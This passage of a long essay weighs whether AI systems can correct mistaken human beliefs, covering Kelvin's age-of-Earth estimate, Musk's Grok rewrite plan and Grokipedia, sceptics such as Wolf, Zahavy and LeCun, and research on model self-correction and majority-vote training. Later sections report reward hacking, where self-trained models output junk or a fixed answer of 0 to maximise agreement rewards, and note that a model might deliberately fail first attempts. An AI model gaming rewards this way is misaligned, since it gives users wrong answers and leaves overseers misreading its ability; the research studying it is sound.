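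The nineteenth-century dispute about the age of the Earth shows how this could work. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, treated the Earth as a solid body that began hot and had been losing heat by conduction ever since. On those assumptions its age is

t = T² ÷ (π · κ · G²)

Here T is the starting temperature, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is how much warmer the ground gets with each foot of depth. Kelvin used 7,000°F for T, 400 square feet per year for κ, and 1°F per 50 feet, or 0.02, for G. This gives 49,000,000 ÷ 0.503, or just under 100 million years. But Charles Darwin had estimated in 1859 that one valley in southern England took about 300 million years to erode.

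Anyone who read both could tell, without measuring anything, that at least one statement was false, but they couldn't tell which. They could have removed the contradiction by rejecting Darwin's estimate, by raising the starting temperature to about 12,300°F, since the age increases with the square of that temperature, or by giving up the assumption that heat leaves the Earth only by conduction through solid rock.

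Both figures were wrong. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the chalk Darwin was writing about is no more than about 100 million years old, so its erosion can't have taken 300 million years. (Darwin removed the estimate from later editions.) Pure reasoning did make some progress. In 1895 the engineer John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed out that if heat moved more easily deep inside the Earth, the same measurements would fit a much greater age. Evidence that nobody had in 1862, from the radioactive decay of elements in rocks, settled the question.

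The philosophical objection to this approach is that a set of beliefs can be consistent and still false. If no geologist or biologist had written about the Earth's age, nothing in the record would have contradicted Kelvin's account, and a model could have studied that record indefinitely without finding a reason to doubt him. A contradiction is much stronger evidence of error than consistency is of truth.

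Defenders of the approach can correctly reply that some beliefs deserve more confidence than others, so a reasoner can usually make a good guess about which one to drop. Probability theory shows how. Suppose a model reading in 1880 assigned a 90% chance that Kelvin's assumptions were right and a 60% chance that the longer timescale was, and treated the two as independent. The chance that both were right would be 54%, but they contradict each other, so that case is ruled out. Of the remaining 46 percentage points, the longer timescale is wrong in 40 and Kelvin's assumptions are wrong in 10, including 4 in which both are wrong. The model should therefore assign an 87% chance that the longer timescale is wrong and only a 22% chance that Kelvin's assumptions are.

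That conclusion would have been reasonable given those numbers, but it would have led away from the truth. The numbers would have come from the record, where Kelvin's physics had more prestige and precision than geologists' guesses about erosion. Repetition makes this worse, because a thousand textbooks that copy one estimate contain only one piece of evidence for it, and a model has to work out which texts are copies to avoid counting that evidence a thousand times. So the reply defends the method only when the true belief has the better support on record. In most of the famous corrections, the mistaken belief had the better support.

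### Why mathematics is different

The objection is much weaker in mathematics, because mathematicians don't have to guess which belief to drop. Suppose they assume a conjecture, combine it with theorems that they have already proved, and derive a contradiction. The theorems are secure, so the conjecture is false. Kelvin and Darwin had no premises that were secure in this way. (A proof can have a gap that nobody noticed, as Aumann's did, but a program such as Lean can check for that.)

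Even in mathematics, overturning a belief takes more than finding contradictions between known results. Erdős's conjecture agreed with everything mathematicians had proved for 80 years. To disprove it, the model had to build an arrangement of points that nobody had described. But building it required no new facts about the world, and people could check the result.

OpenAI's researchers value mathematics for this reason. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck says that mathematical problems are clearly stated, their answers can be checked, and nobody argues about whether a result is correct. He expects progress in other sciences to follow because OpenAI's training methods aren't specific to mathematics. Some of the skill probably will carry over, since a model that has learned to keep track of a hundred-page argument should also be better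 at biology. But other sciences lack the same agreement about what counts as correct, and that agreement made the skill so effective in mathematics. Chen's expectation that theoretical researchers, at least, could benefit a lot is a bit narrower and seems better supported.

### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

Elon Musk has proposed the boldest version of this view. *'Too much garbage'* (Kumar, 2025) reports that in June 2025 he announced that his company xAI would use the next version of its chatbot Grok, which he expected to reason much better, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". Grok would add missing information and remove errors, and xAI would then retrain it on the result. Musk also asked X users to submit "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant things that are politically incorrect but true (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus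 of human knowledge"*).

The plan has some initial plausibility. Suppose a body of text contains 900 true statements and 100 false ones, and a model judges 90% of each correctly. If it deletes everything it judges false, 810 true statements and 10 false ones will remain, raising the share of true statements from 90% to almost 99%. A model trained on that text might judge the next batch better.

But this assumes that the model is as good at recognizing false statements as true ones, which is unlikely if it learned from the same text. If it wrongly accepts 90 of the 100 false statements and still deletes 90 true ones, 810 true and 90 false statements will remain, so the text will be 100 statements shorter but still 90% accurate.

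The rewrite would also remove evidence that a better model would need. If Grok had existed in 1880 and reached Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, it would have deleted the case for an older Earth as an error. Its successor, trained on a record with nothing to contradict that estimate, would have been more confident in the wrong answer. Deleting evidence is worse than disagreeing with it because later readers can't undo the deletion. This seems to be the most serious flaw in the plan, and it has nothing to do with anyone's politics.

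Other critics have focused on who would decide what counts as an error. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models, said the plan was straight out of Orwell's *1984*. In his view, Musk had failed to make Grok share his beliefs and now meant to rewrite history to fit them. Some of xAI's earlier conduct supports the suspicion. The Decoder lists several cases, including one in February 2025, when an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorized and reversed it.

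The best reply to Marcus is that a bad motive doesn't make an edit wrong. Encyclopedia and textbook writers also have biases and decide what to leave out. If Grok's reasoning were good enough, its corrections would be right whatever Musk hoped to find. This reply is fair, but it requires some way for outsiders to check the corrections. If xAI kept the original text and gave the evidence for every change, critics could test Musk's claim instead of arguing about his character.

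The following months at xAI give some idea of how this has worked in practice. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. The company apologized and blamed a code change that had made Grok too likely to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. It released Grok 4 the same week. It is unclear whether xAI has ever retrained a model on a fully rewritten corpus, but in October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, with about 885,000 articles. A month earlier, Musk had said Grok would write it by taking a page from a source such as Wikipedia, judging what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewriting the page accordingly.

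Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What Did Elon Change?* (2025). Much of Grokipedia was very close to Wikipedia, though its articles were usually much longer. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more than others. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars, known for conspiracy theories, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum.

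The study measured similarity and sources, not whether each changed sentence was true, so it can't rule out that Grok corrected some real errors. A citation to Stormfront could also be there to document what its members say. But a reasoner that was finding contradictions throughout human knowledge should turn up mistakes in chemistry and medieval history as well as in politics. Grok instead departed from Wikipedia most on subjects where people disagree most, where claims are hardest to prove or quickly test, and where a model's owner is most likely to have opinions of his own.

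## The view that current systems cannot question what they were taught

Silver expects AI to correct people once it can run its own experiments, and OpenAI's researchers expect it to make a lot of progress by reasoning. Both views assume that a model will use any evidence it finds against an accepted belief. Sceptics doubt this. They think language models are very good at learning what people know and poor at questioning it, though they disagree about why.

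### Wolf's good student

In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, predicted that current trends would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI could compress a century of scientific discoveries into five to ten years.

He argues partly from his own life. He was a straight-A student who could guess what an exam would ask, and he was shocked to find during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher. If an idea wasn't in a book, he could produce only minor variations on what was, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He suspects that being good at school was part of the problem. In his view, people wrongly imagine Einstein as a good student, only more so. (Einstein did fail his first entrance exam in Zurich, as Wolf says, but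 he was 16, about two years younger than usual, and did very well in mathematics and physics.)

Wolf thinks AI companies are making the same mistake. They measure progress with tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, whose questions are extremely hard but have answers the examiners know. He argues that a breakthrough starts with someone asking whether everyone is wrong. Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes around the Sun when nearly every authority said the opposite. Einstein assumed that light has the same speed for every observer, which still contradicts common sense. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed editing genes with CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses.

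Some of these examples support him better than others. Copernicus defied the experts, but his preface named ancient writers who had made the Earth move, so the idea was in the equivalent of his training data as a minority view. CRISPR barely involved overturning a belief. Biologists demonstrated its role in immunity only in 2007, five years before the gene-editing proposal, and nobody had been teaching that it couldn't edit genes. It looks more like the unnoticed connections that supporters of reasoning over existing knowledge hope to find. Special relativity is his best example, because Einstein had to give up an assumption that almost everyone shared.

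Wolf also calls AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol impressive, but still a straight-A student's answer to a problem defined by the rules of Go. He says the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent Go. In mathematics, it might be to connect two unrelated fields in a way that opens up a new area of research. He expected AI to soon write a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians, but without making a breakthrough of that kind.

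AlphaGo could not choose a different game, which is a fair answer to people who treat its move 37 against Lee Sedol as proof of genius. But the move does count against the complaint that AI systems only agree with what they were taught, because it shows that AlphaGo could disagree with people about how to play.

Wolf's statement that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is out of date. Fourteen months after he wrote it, OpenAI's model used number theory to refute Erdős's conjecture in geometry.

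### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, makes a stronger claim in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the step that produces a new scientific theory. He calls this step a jump, after a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. In this cycle, a scientist jumps from experience to basic assumptions, deduces what follows from them, and checks the results against experience.

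Zahavy describes the jump using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with beans. If you know that all the beans in a bag are white and you take a handful from it, you can deduce that those beans are white. If you don't know what the bag contains but every handful comes out white, you can infer by induction that all its beans are white. And if you find white beans on the table beside a bag of white beans, you may guess that they came from the bag. Peirce called this abduction, an inference to something that would explain a surprising fact.

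According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet described.

His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory an object has an inertial mass m_i, which determines how hard it is to accelerate, and a gravitational mass m_g, which determines how strongly gravity pulls it. A falling object therefore accelerates at

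a = (m_g ÷ m_i) · g

All objects fall alike only if gravitational and inertial mass are always equal. Experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion, though Newton's theory gave no reason for it. The one known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century, that the theory did not predict. Astronomers had tried to explain it with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan.

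Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have led from Newtonian physics to general relativity. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce, and adding a planet would have been an easier fix than rethinking space and time. Deduction couldn't have done it either, because it only works out the consequences of existing assumptions.

He concedes, though, that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity by deduction if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. It might even have avoided the error that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak.

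According to Zahavy, a model couldn't have supplied the assumption that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that is accelerating through deep space. When she lets go of a stone and a feather, the floor reaches both at once, as if they had fallen together under gravity. She cannot distinguish the two situations from inside the box, so Einstein treated them as the same. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass is then no longer a coincidence. Gravity must also bend light, because a beam crossing the accelerating box would appear to curve downwards.

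Zahavy thinks Einstein made his discovery by simulating a physical sensation for which no words yet existed, while a language model has only words. He proposes world models, which are simulated environments where an AI can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences, so a mathematical discovery wouldn't refute it.

The argument about induction overlooks errors that show up as conflicts between theories. Newton's theory made excellent predictions, but it seriously conflicted with special relativity, because its gravity acts instantly at any distance and special relativity lets no influence travel faster than light. Zahavy says that this kind of clash motivated Einstein, and that an AI searching for inconsistencies might have found it. His case therefore depends on whether an AI could go from noticing the conflict to thinking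 of Einstein's thought experiment about the box.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In April 2026 he told an audience that the AI industry's expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence is "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He objects that almost none of the systems companies now build to take actions can predict what those actions will do, though he doesn't deny that language models are useful.

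Like Silver and Sutton, LeCun wants an AI to have a world model that predicts the results of its actions, so that it can compare plans before acting. He emphasizes training on video, audio and other sensor data. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to try this.

He argues that text alone provides too little to learn from. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest language model. The arithmetic is plausible. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in four years. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, that comes to about 115 trillion bytes, which is in the range of the text used to train a large model. But what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and a page of physics contains conclusions that a child might not reach in a lifetime of watching the world. The comparison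 shows that text leaves out a lot, but not that discovery requires what is missing.

LeCun's claim is also about a different goal from correcting human beliefs, and a system that can't load a dishwasher might still overturn a belief in number theory. His objection matters most where correcting people depends on designing an experiment, because the system has to predict what its apparatus will do. If a system built around a language model could reliably plan physical work in unfamiliar laboratories, that would be strong evidence against him. He might reply that a model trained on enough video is no longer a language model, so it would help to settle that definition before running the test.

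### The claim that models are not trained to disagree

Wolf's complaint that current models are yes-men is about incentives, and different training could make it false without changing the type of model. The usual reply is that rewarding correct answers doesn't favour agreement, so the complaint applies mainly where people rate the answers or write the answer key.

But this reply is incomplete, because accepted answers are usually right. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 questions, the accepted answer is right on 9,900 of them, and a perfectly accurate verifier gives a point for each correct answer. A model that always gives the accepted answer scores 9,900. Another model corrects 50 of the 100 errors but also wrongly rejects 99 of the accepted answers that were right, so it scores 9,900 − 99 + 50 = 9,851. Training would push it towards agreement even though nobody had rewarded agreement itself.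 Correcting those 50 errors raises the score only if the model wrongly rejects fewer than 50 of the 9,900 right answers. Open problems avoid this difficulty because they have no established answer to copy.

To refute the claim, researchers would have to show that, without being prompted to look for mistakes, an ordinarily trained model rejects accepted beliefs when they are wrong but seldom when they are right. They could plant false statements in a set of textbooks, train a model on the books together with measurements that contradict those statements, and then ask it routine questions about both the false statements and the true ones. They should also read the model's reasoning if they can. If the model works out the right answer but gives the textbook's, it can question what it was taught but has learned not to say so.

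### The claim that models cannot form new concepts

Zahavy claims that current systems cannot question what they were taught, and many people hold a looser version of this view. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes the objection that language models recombine what they learned, whereas special relativity required scientists to abandon their concepts.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because Einstein kept an existing formula for time and changed what people understood it to describe. Zahavy notes that Henri Poincaré treated the time it gives as "fictitious time". In special relativity, Einstein took it to be the time that a moving clock really shows, so a clock travelling at 60% of the speed of light records 8 hours while clocks at rest record 10.

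Anyone who says that a machine can't in principle question what it was taught should also explain how people do it, since a human brain also has to work with what it has inherited and learned. Zahavy, to his credit, proposes that people do it by imagining physical sensations, which makes his claim open to counterexamples.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) uses the example of Max Planck, who assumed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. He didn't reach this idea by imagining a sensation, so the example counts against the claim that forming a new concept requires a body. But it doesn't show that a new concept can arise with little help from data. The paper says Planck was reacting to a prediction of infinite energy in classical physics, whereas historians generally think that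 new measurements mattered more. He first found a formula that fitted them and then introduced the packets to derive it.

They also describe a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from quantum theory and a hypothetical particle that carries gravity. This shows that more than one route exists, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would have found Feynman's route first, because he already knew the equations he was trying to reach.

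Balani and Panda remain sceptical of language models for a different reason. They think a system will abandon a basic rule only if its errors make it use more energy, and a language model with fixed parameters uses no more energy when it is wrong than when it is right. They haven't tested whether such an energy penalty would help. Their argument also leaves out training, where reinforcement learning does penalise errors in the way that matters, by changing the model that made them.

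Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, replies that one genuine example would refute a blanket claim that AI cannot do something. He sets four conditions for showing that a model has discovered that two apparently different structures are the same. The prompt must not supply the connection, the model must say exactly which part corresponds to which, the connection must have a consequence that others can check, and the check must come after the idea. He describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Fable 5, shown a diagram from a model of gravitational waves, matched the mathematics behind it to a method for mapping mass in the universe. Farmer had told it to look for similar images, and the same research workflow did the checking, so he presents the case as a sign of what is possible, not proof of a general ability.

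The main question is whether such a match would count as a new concept. Einstein's principle can be described as the discovery that two apparently different things are the same. If Farmer's kind of discovery counts, Zahavy's distinction between recombining and inventing is hard to maintain. Otherwise, Zahavy needs to explain what Einstein did beyond finding a match.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) breaks the jump into steps that researchers can test separately. One of its puzzles describes a hidden set of at most three things. The data point to one of them, and the simplest answer is that there are no others. But the puzzle adds an operation that leaves that thing unchanged, has to change something else, and restores the original arrangement when applied twice. With only one other thing, the operation would have nothing to swap it with, so the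 model has to invent two things that don't appear in the data.

They tested 14 models on puzzles with such constraints, and the models gave the excluded default answer once in 13,300 responses. The three models that did best on the main set solved 159 of 162. This is good evidence that a model can give up its first idea when told the constraints. In Einstein's case, the hard part was arguably thinking of the constraint, and they didn't test whether models can do that.

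The clearest refutation would be a model that proposed a fruitful concept after training only on text written before anyone had thought of it, as in the proposed tests on old physics. Researchers would need to know what that text contained. Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can verify that a finding is new when outsiders can't search the training data. Researchers would also need to agree on what counts as a new concept before seeing the result, because almost any idea looks like a recombination once somebody has explained it.

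### The claim that models do not choose their own questions

Wolf's remark about inventing Go is about who chooses the problem. He is largely right that people do this in most current work, and OpenAI's researchers did give their model a list of Erdős's problems. But that describes how people use the systems and doesn't show that a model couldn't choose its own problems. A model can also correct people on a question they chose, as happened with Erdős's conjecture. The limitation still matters because people may not think to ask about the mistakes they share most widely.

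To refute this view, a system would have to be given only a broad subject and ask a question that experts hadn't asked and whose answer changed what they believed. The experimenters would have to count all of its questions, because if it produced 10,000 and a physicist picked the one worth pursuing, the physicist would have made the choice that Wolf cares about.

Requiring the system to start from nothing would be too strict. Einstein began working on gravity in 1907 because the physicist Johannes Stark had commissioned him to write a review of relativity. He had to fit each branch of physics into the new theory. Electrodynamics needed no changes and mechanics needed a few, but Einstein wasn't satisfied with a theory that covered only steady motion, so he asked about acceleration. A fair test could give a system an equally routine assignment and see whether it raised a question beyond the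 assignment.

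## Whether a model can find its own mistakes without outside help

A model that has learned a false belief from people will repeat it in its answers. To correct people, the model must therefore be able to reject an answer it would normally give. Researchers have tested this ability since 2023, and models did poorly in the early tests.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked a model a question, had it review its answer for mistakes, and then had it answer again using the review. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure with and without using the correct answers in this way, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and CommonSenseQA,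 a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The table gives the percentage of right answers with up to two rounds of review.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, stopping once right | Reviewed with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

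Even the gains with help may not reflect much insight. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who learns that an answer is wrong and picks at random from the other four, twice if necessary, will find the right one half the time. Guessing this way would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to what GPT-3.5 achieved with help.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. The request for a review may also have led models to change right answers, since it implies that something is wrong and many of the wrong options in CommonSenseQA sound relevant. None of the three wordings the researchers tried on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 raised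 accuracy above that of the first answers.

These models are old, and the stronger ones lost less accuracy. With the most neutral wording, Llama 2 dropped from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K, while GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 91.5% to 90%. The study is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a model that answers questions well can still be bad at telling when its answers are wrong.

### Training a model to correct itself

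The most direct remedy is to train a model on examples of good corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* describes how researchers at Google DeepMind tried this before they developed their own method, SCoRe. They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of 500 competition problems at the first attempt. When they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error, its accuracy fell to 41.4%. It corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%, nearly a third of those it had first solved.

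In one experiment, researchers trained a model to imitate its own successful corrections, which made it worse at correcting itself. Every example began with a wrong answer, so the model never saw a case in which it should leave its answer alone. After they added examples in which both attempts were right, its accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points between the first attempt and the second. Training it instead on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem produced a gain of 1.8 points. When they added pairs of right answers to that data, the second attempt never fixed a wrong answer or spoiled a right one.

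The researchers found two reasons for these failures. First, a model trained on a fixed collection of corrections learns to repair the mistakes in that collection, but the training also changes the model, which then makes different mistakes. Training on fresh attempts by the current model avoids this. Second, even with fresh attempts, the model can learn to give its best answer on the first attempt and then repeat it. On the training problems, that strategy gets as much reward as real self-correction, and it seems to be easier to learn. Models trained with ordinary RL learned the same strategy. Both of their attempts improved, but the difference between them hardly changed.

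SCoRe prevents this with two stages of training. In the first stage only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strict penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. Apart from a small general penalty, training maximizes

r₂ − β · D

Here r₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 if wrong. D measures how far the model's probabilities for its first attempt have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model can't do well by perfecting its first answer and copying it, so it has to learn to do something different the second time.

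In the second stage both attempts earn rewards and the strict penalty on the first attempt goes away. The first attempt earns r₁, which is again 1 or 0. The second earns r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), where α is a constant, preferably above 1. The extra term is a bonus for improvement and a penalty for getting worse:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second attempt | If α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
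| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −α | −2 |

After this training, Gemini solved 60.0% of the problems at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. The often-quoted gain of 15.6 points is the difference between losing 11.2 points on revision before the training and gaining 4.4 after it. Most of that gain came from ruining fewer correct answers. The share of problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell by 14.4 points, from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points, from 4.6% to 5.8%. The second figure slightly understates the improvement, since the trained model had fewer wrong answers left to correct. On the 500 test problems, the trained model corrected 29 wrong answers and ruined 7 right ones.

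The method did better on programming. After training with it on a different set of problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts on the HumanEval problems. Without this training, it gained only 3 points. Both stages seem to matter. On the competition problems, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

When α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers. With α = 2, the totals are 3 points and 2 points. If training credits the first attempt with the reward that comes later, a model could learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose. There is little sign that this happened. First attempts became more accurate on the competition problems, and on HumanEval they got worse by only about two problems out of 164.

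After this training, a model finds some of its own mistakes without outside help, which Huang and colleagues' models failed to do. Although the model produced its own attempts and corrections during training, it relied heavily on outside help, because the rewards came from known answers to the mathematics problems and from tests for the programs. If an answer key contained a common misconception, a model would receive the full bonus for replacing the true answer with the commonly believed one.

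Most later work develops the method without removing this dependence. *PAG* (2025) trains a model to solve problems and verify its own solutions at the same time, without a separate warm-up stage. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) teaches a model to correct single steps instead of whole solutions, and *MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies self-correction to a model that writes code to reproduce a chart. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) retrained SCoRe on two other models as a comparison for its own method, and again gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews this line of work and attributes its results mainly to feedback about outcomes.

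### What a model needs to be its own judge

Without an answer key, a model can train itself to be more accurate only if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are right, and approves 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The approved attempts are 60% right, so the gap is 20 points, and training on them could bring the model's accuracy closer to 60%. If it had approved half of the right attempts and half of the wrong ones, the approved attempts would still have been 40% right, and training on them would not have made the model more accurate.

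The gap also limits how far such training can go. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) argues that a model can't create information it doesn't already have. On this account, the training "sharpens" the model, so that it immediately produces the answers it would have approved after checking many. Such a model could still work out new consequences of what it already knows, but it couldn't find the results of measurements nobody has made.

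The simplest way to use the gap is to have the model evaluate its own answers. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (2023) uses these evaluations as the reward. But a misconception that leads the model to a wrong answer will probably also lead it to approve that answer.

### Training on the majority vote

Taking a vote among many attempts seems to work better than having a model debate its answers. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K problems. With nine responses per problem, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. If the model makes different mistakes in different attempts, the wrong answers tend to split the vote.

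*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a reward. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that match it earn 1 and the others earn 0. The model can train on the test questions themselves because it never sees the correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, the competition that DeepSeek also used, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

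The training can also make a model more accurate than the majority vote it started with. In one experiment, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy on a single attempt ended up more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. Better attempts produced more accurate votes, which then provided better rewards.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with better reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen model got 25.9% right on the easiest of five difficulty levels in one mathematics test, but 36.3% on the middle level. A model held back mainly by its mathematics should do better on easy problems than on harder ones. During training, its responses to the easiest problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens (pieces of text) to about 600, and its accuracy on them rose to 71.2%. It may largely have learned to stop rambling and state an answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved in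 earlier research when trained on random rewards, apparently because test questions had leaked into its training text. But leaked Qwen data can't explain all of the improvement, since a Llama model's AIME score also rose, from 4.6% to 10.0%.

More surprisingly, the method worked on the AIME even though the vote was usually wrong. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 15, and ten attempts give 12 twice, 15 once and seven other numbers once each. 12 wins the vote, but the seven other wrong answers still correctly earn 0 because they differ from 12, so 70% of the rewards are right.

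This explanation is incomplete, because accurate rewards for wrong answers can't teach the model the right one. In that example, training reinforces only 12 and discourages every other answer, including 15. It seems more likely that the model learns mostly from questions where the vote is right, and that some of the skill carries over to the others, as it did when Yang and colleagues trained a model on a half-wrong answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain why voting often works as well as an answer key, describes the conditions for success as unsettled.

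The gains can also disappear. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with a similar voting reward on 17,398 mathematics problems. For the first few hundred steps, it improved about as fast as a model trained with the true answers. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward rose sharply. It had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This earned the highest possible reward because the reward depended on whether the model's answers matched each other, not on whether they were correct.

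*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel. Every attempt ended in 0, so every attempt earned full marks. The reward had taught the model to ignore the results of calculations it could still do.

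Shafayat and colleagues point out that stopping training in time avoids the collapse, and that a small set of questions with known answers is enough to show when to stop. This is practical, but the known answers are a little of the outside help that the method was meant to avoid. Other researchers have tried to make the vote safer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check the answers before the vote, while TTRL-Guard checks the attempts for signs that the right answer is disappearing from them. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such safeguards reduce the problem, but a reward based on consensus still doesn't independently guarantee that an answer is correct.

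### When the most common answer is false

Voting is especially poor at correcting shared beliefs. Suppose a model in Silver's flat world answers a question about the Earth's shape ten times, seven times with "flat" and three times with "round". "Flat" wins the vote, so each flat answer gets a reward of 1 and each round answer gets 0. DeepSeek's update rule then gives each flat answer an advantage of +0.65 and each round answer −1.53.

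If eight attempts say "flat" in the next training round, each "round" answer gets −2.00. If nine do, the one "round" answer gets −3.00. The penalty for each true answer therefore grows as true answers become rarer. Once all ten attempts agree, the model can learn nothing more from the question. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the updates. If each training round doubled the odds of the winning answer, the share of "flat" answers would rise from 70% to 82%, then 90%, then 95%, and would pass 99% after six rounds.

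*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result. When the reward favours a model's most likely answer, training pushes that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not the answer is true. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), the most common answer's share of the attempts rose significantly faster when a model trained on its own votes than when it trained on the true answers.

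More attempts don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failed vote from one caused by an unlucky sample. A larger sample fixes only the second kind. In the flat-Earth example, the round answers can win only if the sample is unrepresentative. They would win outright about 5% of the time with ten attempts, but less than once in a thousand votes with 64.

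Voting is more likely to work on mathematics problems because there are so many ways to get them wrong. At the start of the AIME experiment, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of attempts. With a popular misconception, however, everyone who shares it gives the same wrong answer. Success on mathematics problems is therefore poor evidence that voting could remove beliefs that people share.

### Rewarding answers that fit together

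A vote looks at one question at a time. If a model's answers to different questions could check each other, the false ones might stand out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method at Anthropic that works this way. The model has to label a large set of claims as true or false, and the method searches for the labels with the highest score:

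score = α · (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

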